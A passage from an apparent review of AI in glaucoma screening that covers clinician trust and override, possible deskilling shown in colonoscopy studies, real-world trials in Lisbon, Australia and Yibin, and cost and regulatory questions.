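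The confidence labels in Xu and colleagues' Beijing system show how this could work for glaucoma. The system was about 98% accurate on the cases it labelled as confident and 87% accurate on the others. If clinicians decided only the low-confidence cases and got about 95% of them right, overall accuracy would rise from about 95% to about 97%. If they got only 80% right, it would fall to 93%. The clinicians would be reading the photographs that are hardest for the system, so a service would have to test whether they could beat 87% on those.

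Practice with feedback might also help. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis, argues that the meta-analysis reached its pessimistic conclusion because the experiments were designed with too little attention to human learning. Learning from experience is hard in glaucoma detection because an optometrist may wait months to hear whether a referral was right, and may never hear what happened to a patient who wasn't referred.

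### Stated trust and actual reliance

As in the Johns Hopkins experiment, clinicians' stated trust in a system does not show whether they would reject its mistakes. Two theses from the University of Waterloo in Canada examined what makes optometrists trust a glaucoma system. *Designing for Trust* (Karim, 2025) analysed interviews with 19 optometrists who had used a mock system on two real patients, each with three visits. One version gave them only fundus photographs, and the other added OCT scans, visual fields and medical history. *Understanding Human Decision Variability and the Effects of AI System Data Modality*, which seems to draw on the same sessions, found significantly higher trust and acceptance for the version with all the tests. The optometrists also made better decisions with that version.

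It is reasonable to trust an AI more when it has more evidence. The optometrists may also have had more evidence in that version, since the patients' cases appeared in the same two forms, so some of the improvement could have come from the OCT scans and visual fields regardless of the AI's advice. Six visits by two patients are also too few to show whether the optometrists trusted the AI more only when it was right or also when it was wrong.

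In Karim's interviews, optometrists' trust in the AI depended partly on whether its decision, and the risk factors it gave weight to, matched their own. If disagreement lowers trust, optometrists will be most sceptical of the AI when it could correct their mistakes. Those interviewed also wanted to know the system's accuracy and the quality of its training data, and they differed over whether it should act as a flagging tool or as a consultant. Karim found that their sense of their own expertise sometimes led them to rely on the AI too much, and that growing familiarity with it helped them adjust their trust.

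People can also rate a system as trustworthy and still be unwilling to act on it. In a usability study described in *Augmented Decisions*, clinicians gave a dashboard that predicts visual field loss an average score of 3.27 for trustworthiness, but 2.64 for their willingness to use it to reduce how often they test patients. They were especially reluctant to do so in severe cases.

### The case for keeping the clinician's override

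If the AI alone is more accurate than a clinician using it, a service might consider relying on the AI alone. One argument against this is that clinicians have information the software does not. *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* lists what a system limited to photographs lacks, including eye pressure, OCT, visual fields, earlier examinations and gonioscopy (an inspection of the eye's drainage angle). Even a system with OCT may have no record that the patient has multiple sclerosis, which, like glaucoma, can thin the nerve fibre layer.

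In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example of such a fact, a formula reliably predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Meehl thought such cases were uncommon, and that people who looked for exceptions would find too many. Overriding the AI is therefore most useful when the clinician can name a specific fact that the AI did not have. A general feeling that the recommendation looks wrong is a weaker reason, and the two glaucoma experiments suggest that clinicians act on it too often. Clinicians in those experiments had little or no information that the AI lacked, so the experiments could not measure how much such facts help.

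An AI can also perform much worse in a new place. If a service had trusted the Chinese results of the system in *Performance of a Deep Learning System and Performance of Optometrists* and removed its optometrists from the decision, it would have missed about two thirds of the referable cases in the British photographs, instead of about one third. If a change of camera cuts a system's accuracy from 95% to 50%, the clinician with AI again does better than the AI alone under the formula, at least with the ophthalmologists' figures.

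Like any accuracy score, the formula also gives every mistake the same weight, however much harm it does. Suppose that, among 100 patients for whom the AI advises no referral, a clinician refers 12, two of whom have glaucoma. This lowers accuracy by eight percentage points. But if a missed case does 20 times as much harm as a false referral, finding the two cases prevents 40 units of harm, while the ten needless referrals cause 10. Similarly, a clinician who cancels referrals that the AI was right to recommend does more harm than the accuracy figure suggests. If its hospital had room for the additional patients, a service could let clinicians add referrals freely but ask them to get a second opinion before cancelling one.

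Accountability is a separate argument for leaving the final decision to a clinician, whoever is more accurate. *Augmented Decisions* recommends that the ophthalmologist keep final authority, and lists medical liability among the main concerns about AI in eye care. Patients who lose sight after a wrong decision can ask a clinician to explain it. In interviews by Hassan and colleagues, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, clinical professionals regarded the ability to understand and override a system's conclusion as a safety feature they would not give up. But responsibility can also distort decisions. An optometrist who expects blame for a missed case but not for a needless referral has a reason to overrule the AI whenever it advises against referring.

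## Whether using AI weakens or improves clinicians' own skill

Clinicians can correct an AI's mistakes only if they can still judge an eye without its help. Most experiments on AI advice measure accuracy while the advice is on the screen. Skill is how accurate the clinician is without the advice, such as when the software has failed or has rejected a blurred photograph. Accuracy with AI can rise while skill falls. For example, an optometrist who was right 75% of the time before using AI might be right 85% of the time with it, but only 70% of the time when it is later unavailable.

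### Less practice or more feedback

One hypothesis is that AI weakens clinicians' skills by reducing practice. A clinician who first sees an AI result of "no glaucoma" has less reason to follow the rim around the optic disc or search for a thin band in the nerve fibre layer, and skills fade without use. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes this loss, called deskilling, from never-skilling, in which trainees never develop a skill because AI does the work they would have learned it from.

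The other hypothesis is that AI improves clinicians' skill. An optometrist who thinks a disc is healthy, then sees the AI flag it, may look again, find a notch in the rim and recognise the next one unaided. AI could be the only quick feedback an optometrist gets on a referral. But if the AI regularly flags large healthy discs, the optometrist may learn to flag them too, which the same paper calls mis-skilling. Kashiwagi and colleagues found that trainees respond more to advice than experts do, so trainees may have the most to gain and to lose.

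Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that AI can either weaken or improve people's skill. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, describe students who did worse at mathematics after losing access to a chatbot that had given them complete solutions, and professional Go players who made better decisions after studying an AI's moves. They suggest that people learn less when the AI lets them skip the problem altogether. Glaucoma software usually leaves the photograph in view, so clinicians can still assess it themselves, but they may not when they are busy.

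### A study that could tell them apart

Researchers would first test clinicians without AI. They would then randomly assign half of them to use AI for several months while the others did the same work without it, and finally test everyone again without AI. The two tests should use different photographs of similar difficulty. Subtracting the change in the group without AI removes the effect of practice:

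effect of AI on skill = change in unaided accuracy with AI use − change in unaided accuracy without AI use

Suppose the AI users improve from 80% to 84% and the others from 80% to 86%. The AI has then reduced its users' improvement by two points, but in a study without a comparison group it would appear to have produced a four-point gain.

### Four doctors in Beijing

The early evidence for glaucoma comes from Gong and colleagues, who gave AI advice to four doctors and later withdrew it from three of them. Two of the four were residents, averaging 4.5 years' experience in ophthalmology, and two were more senior attending doctors, averaging 11 years. None specialised in glaucoma. The AI was the Beijing system that outlines the disc, the cup and any nerve fibre defects.

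The four doctors read 1,000 photographs in five rounds of 200, half of them showing glaucoma. The researchers spread the AI's mistakes evenly, so it was right about 94% of the photographs in every round. All four doctors worked alone in the first round and with AI in the second and third. Only the residents had AI in the fourth round, and only the two doctors who were least accurate in the first three rounds had it in the fifth.

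| Accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A (attending) | 86%, alone | 92.5%, AI | 94%, AI | 91.5%, alone | 94%, AI |
| Doctor B (resident) | 83.5%, alone | 93.5%, AI | 95%, AI | 96%, AI | 95.5%, AI |
| Doctor C (attending) | 93%, alone | 95.5%, AI | 96%, AI | 95%, alone | 95%, alone |
| Doctor D (resident) | 84%, alone | 95.5%, AI | 95.5%, AI | 96%, AI | 93%, alone |
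| All four doctors right | 71.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 87% | 90% |

When the AI was withdrawn, accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points for doctor A, 1 point for doctor C and 3 points for doctor D. But all three were still more accurate than in the first round, by 5.5, 2 and 9 points respectively. Only doctor D's improvement was statistically significant. Doctor B did not do another round without the AI. Gong and colleagues conclude that the doctors learned from the AI as well as being assisted by it.

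The doctors may have learned that half the photographs showed glaucoma, which is less useful than learning to detect it. In the first round, doctors A and D flagged 84 and 82 of the 200 photographs. The AI flagged 104 in every round, and when A and D later worked alone again, they flagged 107 and 100. Doctor A's sensitivity rose from 78% to 95%, while specificity fell from 94% to 88%. Among 10,000 people with a glaucoma prevalence of 2%, that change would mean 34 more cases found and 588 more false referrals. Doctor D's sensitivity rose from 75% to 93% with no loss of specificity, so flagging more photographs cannot fully explain that doctor's improvement.

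The experiment cannot settle the question, mainly because none of its four readers read all five rounds without AI. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that practice alone would have improved the doctors' accuracy. Even if each doctor were equally likely to get better or worse, all three would get better by chance one time in eight. The AI was also absent for only one or two rounds, and the experiment did not test the effects of months of routine use.

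A large enough study of whether using AI changes clinicians' own skill would be feasible. The three doctors' improvements had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If that is typical, researchers would need about 22 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect. With a standard deviation of five points, they would need 44 in each group, or 88 in total, about as many as the 87 optometrists in the Johns Hopkins experiment.

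### AI as a teaching aid

No later study seems to have tested whether AI teaches people to read optic discs. The systematic review *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Knowledge, Attitude, and Performance* found five studies of how AI affects ophthalmology residents' diagnostic performance. All five reported improvements, but none focused on glaucoma. They covered short-sightedness, corneal disease, diabetic retinopathy, ultrasound videos and a set of 13 diseases of the back of the eye.

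Glaucoma researchers could copy the designs of some studies in eye care. In *Artificial intelligence-based pathologic myopia identification system in the ophthalmology residency training program*, researchers randomly assigned 90 residents to learn about severe short-sightedness either by exploring an AI system or from a lecture. Each resident took the same test before and after the 45-minute session. This design shows which teaching method works better in the short term, but not how much residents remember months later.

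People can learn to read optic discs without AI, so it is important to compare AI with other teaching. In *Impact of a short online course*, 43 Vietnamese graders of diabetic eye photographs took a glaucoma course of about five hours. Their average score rose from 33.3% to 55.8%, close to the 58.7% that local ophthalmologists scored without the course. Specificity rose from 48% to 80%, while sensitivity fell from 86% to 80%. The graders saw the same photographs in both tests and there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity. *The Effect of Education on the Assessment of Optic Nerve Head Photographs* found small improvements after training even among glaucoma experts.

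The best evidence that AI can teach people to read medical images comes from two experiments by He and colleagues at a Chinese teaching hospital. The researchers randomly assigned 576 medical trainees, all new to the task, to learn to recognise lung cancer on CT scans with or without AI. Everyone attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then judged 30 scans. The AI judged 25 of these scans correctly. The table shows the trainees' accuracy on scans they judged without AI.

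| When trainees had AI | No AI at any stage | AI earlier, then withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| During the workshop, with detailed measurements | 67.8% | 71.0% |
| During the workshop, with only the location and probability of cancer | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| For the first 15 of the 30 scans | 77.8% | 87.7% |

The first row covers all 30 scans and the others only the last 15, so the figures without AI differ. Using AI while judging cases helped most, adding about 1.5 correct answers out of 15. These trainees disagreed with the AI in 76% of the cases it got wrong and 14% of those it got right, so they were thinking about its advice rather than simply copying it. Prizes for the best performers may have encouraged this.

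The experiments cannot show whether experienced clinicians lose skill, because they tested trainees, who had little skill to lose. The experiments were also short, and trainees who used AI for one session may behave differently from clinicians who use it every day.

AI teaching may also lead people to make the same mistakes. He and colleagues calculated how accurate groups of three trainees would be if they decided by majority vote. Groups that had AI only in the workshop would reach 73.3%, compared with 79.7% if their members' mistakes were independent. This 6.4-point gap was slightly larger than the 5.1-point gap for trainees who never had AI. However, using AI while judging the scans reduced the gap. A second opinion might therefore be less useful if the optometrist and ophthalmologist learned from the same glaucoma software.

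### Lost skill in colonoscopy

Deskilling is a concern in eye care, but apparently no one has measured it there. In the interview study *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*, everyone responsible for delivering AI systems raised the risk, and nobody mentioned that AI might improve skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of physicians in an American survey worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of deskilling in medicine and found only one study, on colonoscopy.

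In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

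| | Examinations | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Detection of advanced adenomas did not clearly change, averaging 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. Cancer detection also showed no clear change, with doctors finding cancers in six patients before and eight after.

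Doctors also found fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it before it arrived, although this difference was not statistically significant. That fits a loss of skill that the AI only partly offset, but it also fits a change in the patients or working conditions. If s is the fall caused by lost skill and x the fall caused by everything else, the study shows only that:

s + x = 6.0 percentage points

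The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity for patients on the waiting list. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tiredness or lack of time could explain the lower detection rate. Osmani also doubts that doctors with over 27 years' experience would lose skill in three months, and thinks they may instead have changed their habits.

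Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do much of the searching. It is also unclear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned to that group. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, and one of these fell 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. Unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, even if skill has not changed. A comparison group of centres that never introduced AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

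A longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, found no decline. They followed doctors at one hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it, choosing patients with similar characteristics. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those of the 53 doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before AI was introduced continued to improve in examinations without AI, while those with lower rates showed no significant change.

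This is reassuring because three years is long enough for a gradual loss of skill to appear. But the study was not randomised and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so the doctors who did use it might have improved even more without it. Doctors in both countries also continued to do many examinations without AI, which may have protected their skills. Doctors who use AI for every patient could lose more skill.

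Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be redirecting their attention to other parts of the task. Their letter has the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They consider this shift safe only if doctors can still manage when the AI fails, and they recommend scheduled practice without it. In a reply published alongside the letter, the Polish researchers say their study offers hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

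### How far colonoscopy resembles reading optic discs

Detecting glaucoma and finding adenomas during colonoscopy both require people to notice faint visual signs, and in both tasks an AI can point to signs they might have missed. A clinician who gets used to waiting for the AI's marker could stop searching carefully for a small disc haemorrhage, just as an endoscopist could stop searching for a small adenoma.

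But colonoscopy depends much more on continuous attention than reading a fundus photograph does. The doctor has to steer the camera, expose folds in the bowel and notice a growth before it leaves the screen. In a photograph, the disc is always visible and the reader can study it for as long as time allows. The difficulty is more often deciding whether the rim is abnormally thin. A habit of waiting for the AI would probably affect a live search sooner than this kind of judgement. The Polish result is therefore a reason to test whether glaucoma clinicians also lose skill, but its six-point fall is not an estimate of how much they would lose.

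Optometrists also get much less feedback than endoscopists, who can learn from a laboratory whether the tissue they removed was an adenoma. Optometrists could therefore learn more from AI than endoscopists do, but they would also have fewer chances to discover that something they had learned from it was wrong.

Skill is easier to measure in reading photographs than in colonoscopy, where every examination is different and nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor missed. A glaucoma service could test its optometrists on a set of photographs with known diagnoses before introducing the software, then test them on new sets every few months with the software switched off. If it introduced the software at some practices later than at others, the practices still waiting for it would be the comparison group.

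## AI in working screening and referral services

Working screening and referral services have to deal with blurred photographs, missed appointments, and patients whose diagnosis is unknown until a specialist examines them. Reader studies avoid these problems by using only usable photographs from patients whose diagnosis is already known. Studies in Portugal and Australia have tested AI under working conditions, but both measured the accuracy of the software, not the accuracy of clinicians after seeing its advice.

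### Screening in a Lisbon health centre

*Artificial intelligence-based glaucoma screening in primary care* (Lima-Cabrita, Wehbi and colleagues, The Lancet Primary Care, 2026) describes a study at a single screening centre in Lisbon. During 2023, the health service invited 1,038 people aged 55 to 65, and 671 came. Of those, 84% had diabetes, because the researchers added the glaucoma check to an existing programme that photographs the eyes of people with diabetes.

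After one day of training for the study, an orthoptist (an eye care professional who is not a doctor) took the photographs without eye drops and measured eye pressure. Software called MONA-GLC calculated a risk score from the photographs. A score of at least 0.73 or a pressure of at least 24 mmHg led to a hospital referral. The researchers had chosen the score threshold in advance from other datasets, so they could not adjust it to improve the software's results in this study. This rule selected 82 people: 62 because of the AI score alone, 16 because of eye pressure alone and four because of both.

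Six glaucoma specialists, working in pairs, also graded all the photographs without seeing the AI scores or eye pressures. A third specialist decided whenever a pair disagreed. The researchers recalled the 77 people whom only the specialists had flagged, so that they could have the same hospital tests. Two ophthalmologists then made the diagnosis from the photographs and a visual field test, without knowing who or what had flagged the patient.

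| | AI score | Specialists in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged, out of 671 | 66 | 118 |
| Flagged people who had the hospital tests | 58 | 83 |
| Glaucoma cases found, out of 40 | 31 | 30 |
| False alarms | 27 | 53 |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 78% (62–89%) | 75% (59–87%) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 95% (93–97%) | 91% (88–93%) |

The AI found about as many cases as specialists who graded photographs for the study, with half the false alarms. Lima-Cabrita and colleagues did not count the referrals that Lisbon's doctors normally make, so the effect on an existing service could be larger or smaller than the halving of unnecessary referrals described in the journal's press release on Scimex, *AI could halve unnecessary glaucoma referrals*.

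The paper also reports that specialists working alone would have referred 234 people, or 35% of those screened. That number seems too high because it counts everyone whom at least one specialist in a pair wanted to refer, which is the 31 people both would have referred plus the 203 they disagreed about. Only one specialist wanted to refer in each disagreement, so the average specialist working alone would have referred about 133 people (31 + 203/2), still twice as many as the AI.

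The AI's misses were less serious than its sensitivity suggests, because all nine people it missed had early glaucoma. It flagged all ten people with moderate or advanced disease. The pressure test caught three of the nine, so the full screening rule found 34 of the 40 cases. Lima-Cabrita and colleagues argue that repeated screening would catch most of the others before they lost much sight. They plan to invite participants back after one to five years, which will test that argument.

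### The people whom nobody examined

Neither the screening rule nor the specialists flagged the remaining 512 people, so none of them had the hospital tests. The analysis counts them all as free of glaucoma. This causes verification bias, the error that arises when people who screen negative are less likely to have the test that would reveal a mistake. Any cases among them would lower the sensitivity of both the AI and the specialists.

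| Undetected cases among the 512 | AI sensitivity | Specialists' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31/40 (78%) | 30/40 (75%) |
| 5 | 31/45 (69%) | 30/45 (67%) |
| 10 | 31/50 (62%) | 30/50 (60%) |
| 20 | 31/60 (52%) | 30/60 (50%) |

Ten cases would be only 2% of the 512, which is plausible because the doctors in Watanabe and colleagues' study found only 55% of glaucoma cases from photographs. The bias has little effect on specificity, because only ten people would move out of a group of nearly 600. It also barely changes the comparison between the AI and the specialists, because both would have missed the same additional cases.

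Missed appointments add to the uncertainty. The analysis leaves out 42 people who did not come for their visual field test. The AI had flagged eight of them, two had high eye pressure, and only the specialists had flagged the other 32. If glaucoma was as common among them as among attendees referred for the same reasons, they had about nine more cases, of which the AI had flagged about four. Its sensitivity would then be about 72%, even if none of the 512 had glaucoma.

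Researchers can correct for verification bias by examining a random sample of the people with negative results. If the Lisbon team had examined 51 of the 512 people in that group, finding one case of glaucoma would have implied about ten in the whole group, but the 95% confidence interval would have run from less than one case to more than 50. A study of this size would have to examine a large share of those people to get a useful estimate.

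### Cost and commercial links in Lisbon

Screening took about five minutes, or two extra minutes for people already having photographs taken for diabetes. Lima-Cabrita and colleagues put the cost at €11.65 per person, including €8.00 for the software. They then simulated the costs and benefits over ten years, using average costs from five European countries.

At a glaucoma prevalence of 1%, the estimated cost of screening was €1,725 per quality-adjusted life year, far below the €20,000 threshold. At a prevalence of 2% or more, screening saved money on average. However, the intervals were very wide. At 1% prevalence, the 95% interval ran from −€114,000 to €124,000 per quality-adjusted life year. At 5%, the average saving was €1,315 per person, but the interval ran from a saving of €7,939 to an additional cost of €4,944. The estimated probability that screening was cost-effective was 76% at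 1% prevalence and 83% at 5%.

The estimated benefit may also be wrong. The paper reports the same gain, 0.222 quality-adjusted life years, whether 1% or 10% of people have glaucoma, although finding more glaucoma should produce a larger gain. If the figure is an average for everyone screened, then at 1% prevalence each person with glaucoma would have to gain about 22 years of full health within ten years, which is impossible. The Dutch model by Boverhof and colleagues estimated a lifetime gain of 0.014 quality-adjusted life years for each person invited. Unless the Lisbon figure describes something other than the average person screened, the economic result is not a sound basis for a decision.

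The low cost also depended on equipment and staff that the diabetes programme already had. Grayson Armstrong of Massachusetts Eye and Ear leads federally funded work on AI screening for glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy in the United States. In *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care* (Steinzor and Armstrong, 2026), Armstrong describes harder conditions, in which many AI tools are expensive and understaffed clinics often have no time to take photographs.

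Two of the Lisbon study's authors have financial links to Mona.Health, which owns the software. Ingeborg Stalmans is a cofounder and shareholder, and Ruben Hemelings has received consulting fees and stock or stock options. The company also gave the researchers a free licence. According to the paper, neither Stalmans nor Hemelings helped design the study, recruit participants or analyse the results. The fixed threshold and masked diagnoses further protected against bias, but a study by a team without such links would still be valuable.

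### An automated camera in Australian general practice

Australian researchers tested AI in general practice clinics, where nobody specialises in eyes. *Prospective pragmatic trial of automated retinal photography and AI glaucoma screening* (Jan, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) recruited 414 people aged 50 or over during ordinary GP visits. The patients used a kiosk with a built-in camera. Recorded instructions tell the patient where to place their head, the camera takes the picture automatically, and the patient and doctor receive a report within seconds, according to *Innovative AI glaucoma screening research recognised at Premier’s Awards*, an announcement by CERA, the research institute that ran the trial. The report assigns the patient to one of three risk categories.

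The software could analyse the images of 277 of the 414 people (66.9%). Among those 277, it had a sensitivity of 65.0%, a specificity of 94.6% and an AUROC of 0.80. The specificity is almost the same as in Lisbon, but the sensitivity is 13 percentage points lower. The results are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different patients, software and methods of confirming glaucoma.

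Among 161 people with no previous diagnosis, the trial identified 18 (11.2%) as having referable glaucoma. If the software made these classifications, its sensitivity and specificity imply about ten correct referrals and eight false positives.

The share of unusable images varies widely between services. In Lisbon, eight people had images of one eye rejected by the software, and nobody had images of both eyes rejected. In *From Algorithm to Care*, Udenia, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a study at six rural centres in southern India in which technicians obtained usable images from 299 of 303 people. The technicians used a handheld camera and gave eye drops to widen the pupil when the first pictures were not good enough. An automated kiosk saves staff time, but it cannot give drops, and it may be less able to help a patient who moves or blinks.

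Cataracts and small pupils are common causes of unusable images. Both are more frequent in older people, who are also more likely to have glaucoma, so a service that treats "no result" as "no glaucoma" would miss people at above-average risk. Udenia and colleagues recommend a separate clinical assessment, for both cataract and possible glaucoma, when a patient's cataracts prevent a good photograph.

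### How many patients reach an eye examination

In the Australian trial, only 37.5% of the people advised to have a further assessment reported seeing an eye care provider, according to Udenia and colleagues. Detection does nothing for a patient who never has the next examination. The share of people with glaucoma who benefit from screening can be no higher than:

share with usable images × sensitivity × share who attend after referral

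With the Australian figures, this is 0.669 × 0.650 × 0.375, or about 16%, assuming people with glaucoma were as likely as everyone else to have usable images and to attend. The table applies the same calculation to 1,000 people, 50 of whom have referable glaucoma, and shows how much each improvement would help.

| | Usable images | Flagged | Reach an eye care provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the Australian trial | 33 | 22 | 8 |
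| Sensitivity rises to 90% | 33 | 30 | 11 |
| Every image is usable | 50 | 33 | 12 |
| Attendance rises to 88% | 33 | 22 | 19 |
| All three improvements | 50 | 45 | 40 |

The 88% is the attendance rate among people the AI flagged in Lisbon. Matching that rate would more than double the number of patients who benefit, while a large improvement in the software would add only three patients. A service could instead refer everyone with an unusable image. That would flag 17 more people with glaucoma, but it would also send about 314 people without glaucoma for an examination, in addition to about 34 whom the software would wrongly flag.

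Some services have raised attendance. Udenia and colleagues cite NYC-SIGHT, an American trial that randomly assigned some groups of people a patient navigator to help them arrange and get to their appointments. With a navigator, 51.8% attended their first eye examination, compared with 38.1% without one. Distance probably matters too. In a screening programme in the Indian state of Odisha that did not use AI, 58.2% of people referred from the community attended, compared with 96.0% of those referred within the hospital.

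### Clinicians with AI advice and real patients

In Lisbon, a fixed rule determined who went to hospital, so no clinician weighed the AI's advice against their own judgement. The Australian trial gave reports to general practitioners, but its main results describe the software's performance. Neither study can therefore show whether the over-reliance and under-reliance on AI found in the reader studies also occur when clinicians see patients.

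CERA states that clinicians with AI assistance were significantly more accurate, consistent and efficient at glaucoma screening than clinicians without it. The announcement gives no figures and does not specify whether the clinicians were assessing patients or stored photographs. It also mentions a second version of the tool, which works with the cameras optometrists already have.

The best evidence from real patients is the randomised trial of EyeFM at a Chinese screening centre, in which ophthalmologists with the system made more correct diagnoses and referral decisions. Ashraf and colleagues report that 33.7% of patients followed referral advice when their doctor had EyeFM, compared with 20.2% when the doctor did not. For self-care advice, the figures were 70.1% and 49.1%. EyeFM also slightly improved the doctors' written reports, and clearer reports may have helped to persuade patients.

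These results may not apply to glaucoma. *Multimodal natural language processing in ophthalmology* lists glaucoma among the trial's target conditions, but Ashraf and colleagues say EyeFM is mainly for retinal diseases such as diabetic retinopathy and macular degeneration.

Some accounts confuse the trial with an earlier reader study. In an Ohio State University article, *Clinical trial shows “eye care copilot” can improve retinal disease diagnoses*, Trinoskey writes that 44 ophthalmologists from several continents took part in the randomised comparison by reading images from the 668 patients. According to Ashraf and colleagues, the 44 belonged to the reader study, and 16 other doctors saw the patients in the trial. The distinction matters because the evidence from real patients comes from one centre in one country.

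Ashraf and colleagues also report that the doctors were better at confirming that an eye was normal, while EyeFM was better at detecting abnormalities. If the same were true of glaucoma, it would be sensible for the software to search for suspicious discs and the clinician to remove its false alarms. But the clinician could also remove correct flags, so a trial would have to count how many of each were removed.

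British researchers planned a trial, HERMES, that is closer to the usual path from optometrist to hospital. It compares ordinary referrals with a digital link that lets hospital specialists review an optometrist's scans remotely (Blandford, Abdi and colleagues, 2022, *Protocol for a qualitative study to explore acceptability, barriers and facilitators*). Part of the trial tests the accuracy of referral recommendations from an AI system that Moorfields Eye Hospital and Google's DeepMind developed. HERMES covers retinal diseases, not glaucoma, and its randomised comparison is between the two kinds of referral, not between clinicians with and without AI.

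The study's methods would suit a glaucoma study, though. The researchers planned to observe consultations, interview patients and staff, and ask clinicians to record themselves explaining their referral decisions. Such recordings could show whether an optometrist rejected the AI's advice because of a fact the software lacked or because of a vague doubt.

### A six-year trial in Yibin

The largest planned study of AI in glaucoma screening is in Yibin, a city in the Chinese province of Sichuan. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Development, validation, and cost-effectiveness analysis*, the protocol for the trial, plan to recruit 28,275 adults. They will randomly assign whole communities, rather than individuals, to one of three groups of 9,425 people:

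- **No screening.** People receive health education and an annual questionnaire, and have an eye examination at the end of the study.
- **Routine screening.** People have an eye pressure test and fundus photographs.
- **Tiered screening.** People first answer a questionnaire about their risk. Only those at high risk have eye tests, and those with suspicious results go to a hospital for diagnosis.

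Recruitment was due to start in October 2025. Participants will be followed for at least six years, and data collection is due to end in December 2032. The main result will be the share of people in whom each approach detects glaucoma. The researchers will also record blindness, quality of life and costs. The trial is especially useful because it includes a group without screening, and the American task force that reviewed glaucoma screening found only one trial that made such a comparison.

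In the tiered group, an ophthalmologist and an AI system from the company Airdoc will read each photograph independently. If they disagree, a glaucoma specialist will decide. Independent reading prevents the ophthalmologist from anchoring on the AI's answer and allows a fair comparison of the two. But the ophthalmologist will never revise a decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the trial will not measure how accurate ophthalmologists are with AI support. It also cannot isolate the AI's effect on detection, because the tiered group differs from the routine group in several ways, including the questionnaire.

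Fu and colleagues plan to reduce verification bias by recalling a random 10% of people with negative results for the full examination. They will count each of these people as about ten when calculating sensitivity and specificity. Because each group has thousands of participants, a 10% sample should give a much better estimate than it would have in Lisbon.

The trial's planned size depends on optimistic assumptions. Fu and colleagues expect routine screening to detect glaucoma in 3.54% of people and tiered screening in 4.54%. The first figure is their estimate of glaucoma's worldwide prevalence among people aged 40 to 80, so routine screening would have to find every case to reach it. The trial is also open to people from the age of 18, and young adults rarely have the disease. Tiered screening would have to find more cases while examining fewer people. New cases over six years could raise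 both figures, but the real difference may be smaller than the one the trial is designed to detect.

People in the same community tend to resemble one another, so a trial that assigns whole communities needs more participants than one that assigns individuals. The increase is:

design effect = 1 + (people per community − 1) × correlation within communities

Fu and colleagues assume 40 people per community and a within-community correlation of 0.005, which gives a design effect of 1.195. The trial would then need 9,425 people in each group and about 700 communities. Recruiting 200 people from each community would raise the design effect to about 2.0 and the number of people needed in each group to about 15,700.

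The trial excludes people whose cataracts or other eye problems prevent a photograph, so it will provide little evidence about the patients for whom the Australian kiosk worked worst. The Singapore trial in *Evaluation of a Community-Based AI-Assisted Visual Impairment Screening Model* is also randomised, but it covers poor vision in general.

### Optometry chains and regulators

Optometry companies have published plans to use AI for referral decisions, but no results so far. In 2026, the optician chain Specsavers announced a partnership with Cascader, a company that grew out of Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London. Mike Horler of Cascader, who is also a consultant for Specsavers, says in Optometry Today's *Exploring the integration of AI in practice* (2026) that Cascader's products are meant primarily to help optometrists with referral decisions.

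Specsavers says in *AI in optometry* that AI could lead to earlier detection, more consistent decisions and more appropriate referrals, but it gives no figures for any of these outcomes. The trade publication Eyesmart describes the partnership as exploratory and says the two companies are still working out how to use the tools before introducing them more widely. When Cascader launched, Moorfields Eye Hospital said that the algorithms behind it were being used only for research.

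Regulators in the United States and Europe generally treat software that helps to diagnose disease as a medical device and assess it for a stated purpose, so approval for one disease does not extend to another. Approval of a camera also does not cover every program that analyses its pictures. Trinoskey reports that clinics at Ohio State University will use cameras from the company Optain to check for glaucoma and other diseases, and that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved the cameras. That approval alone does not show that the agency has assessed how well any software detects glaucoma from the cameras' photographs.

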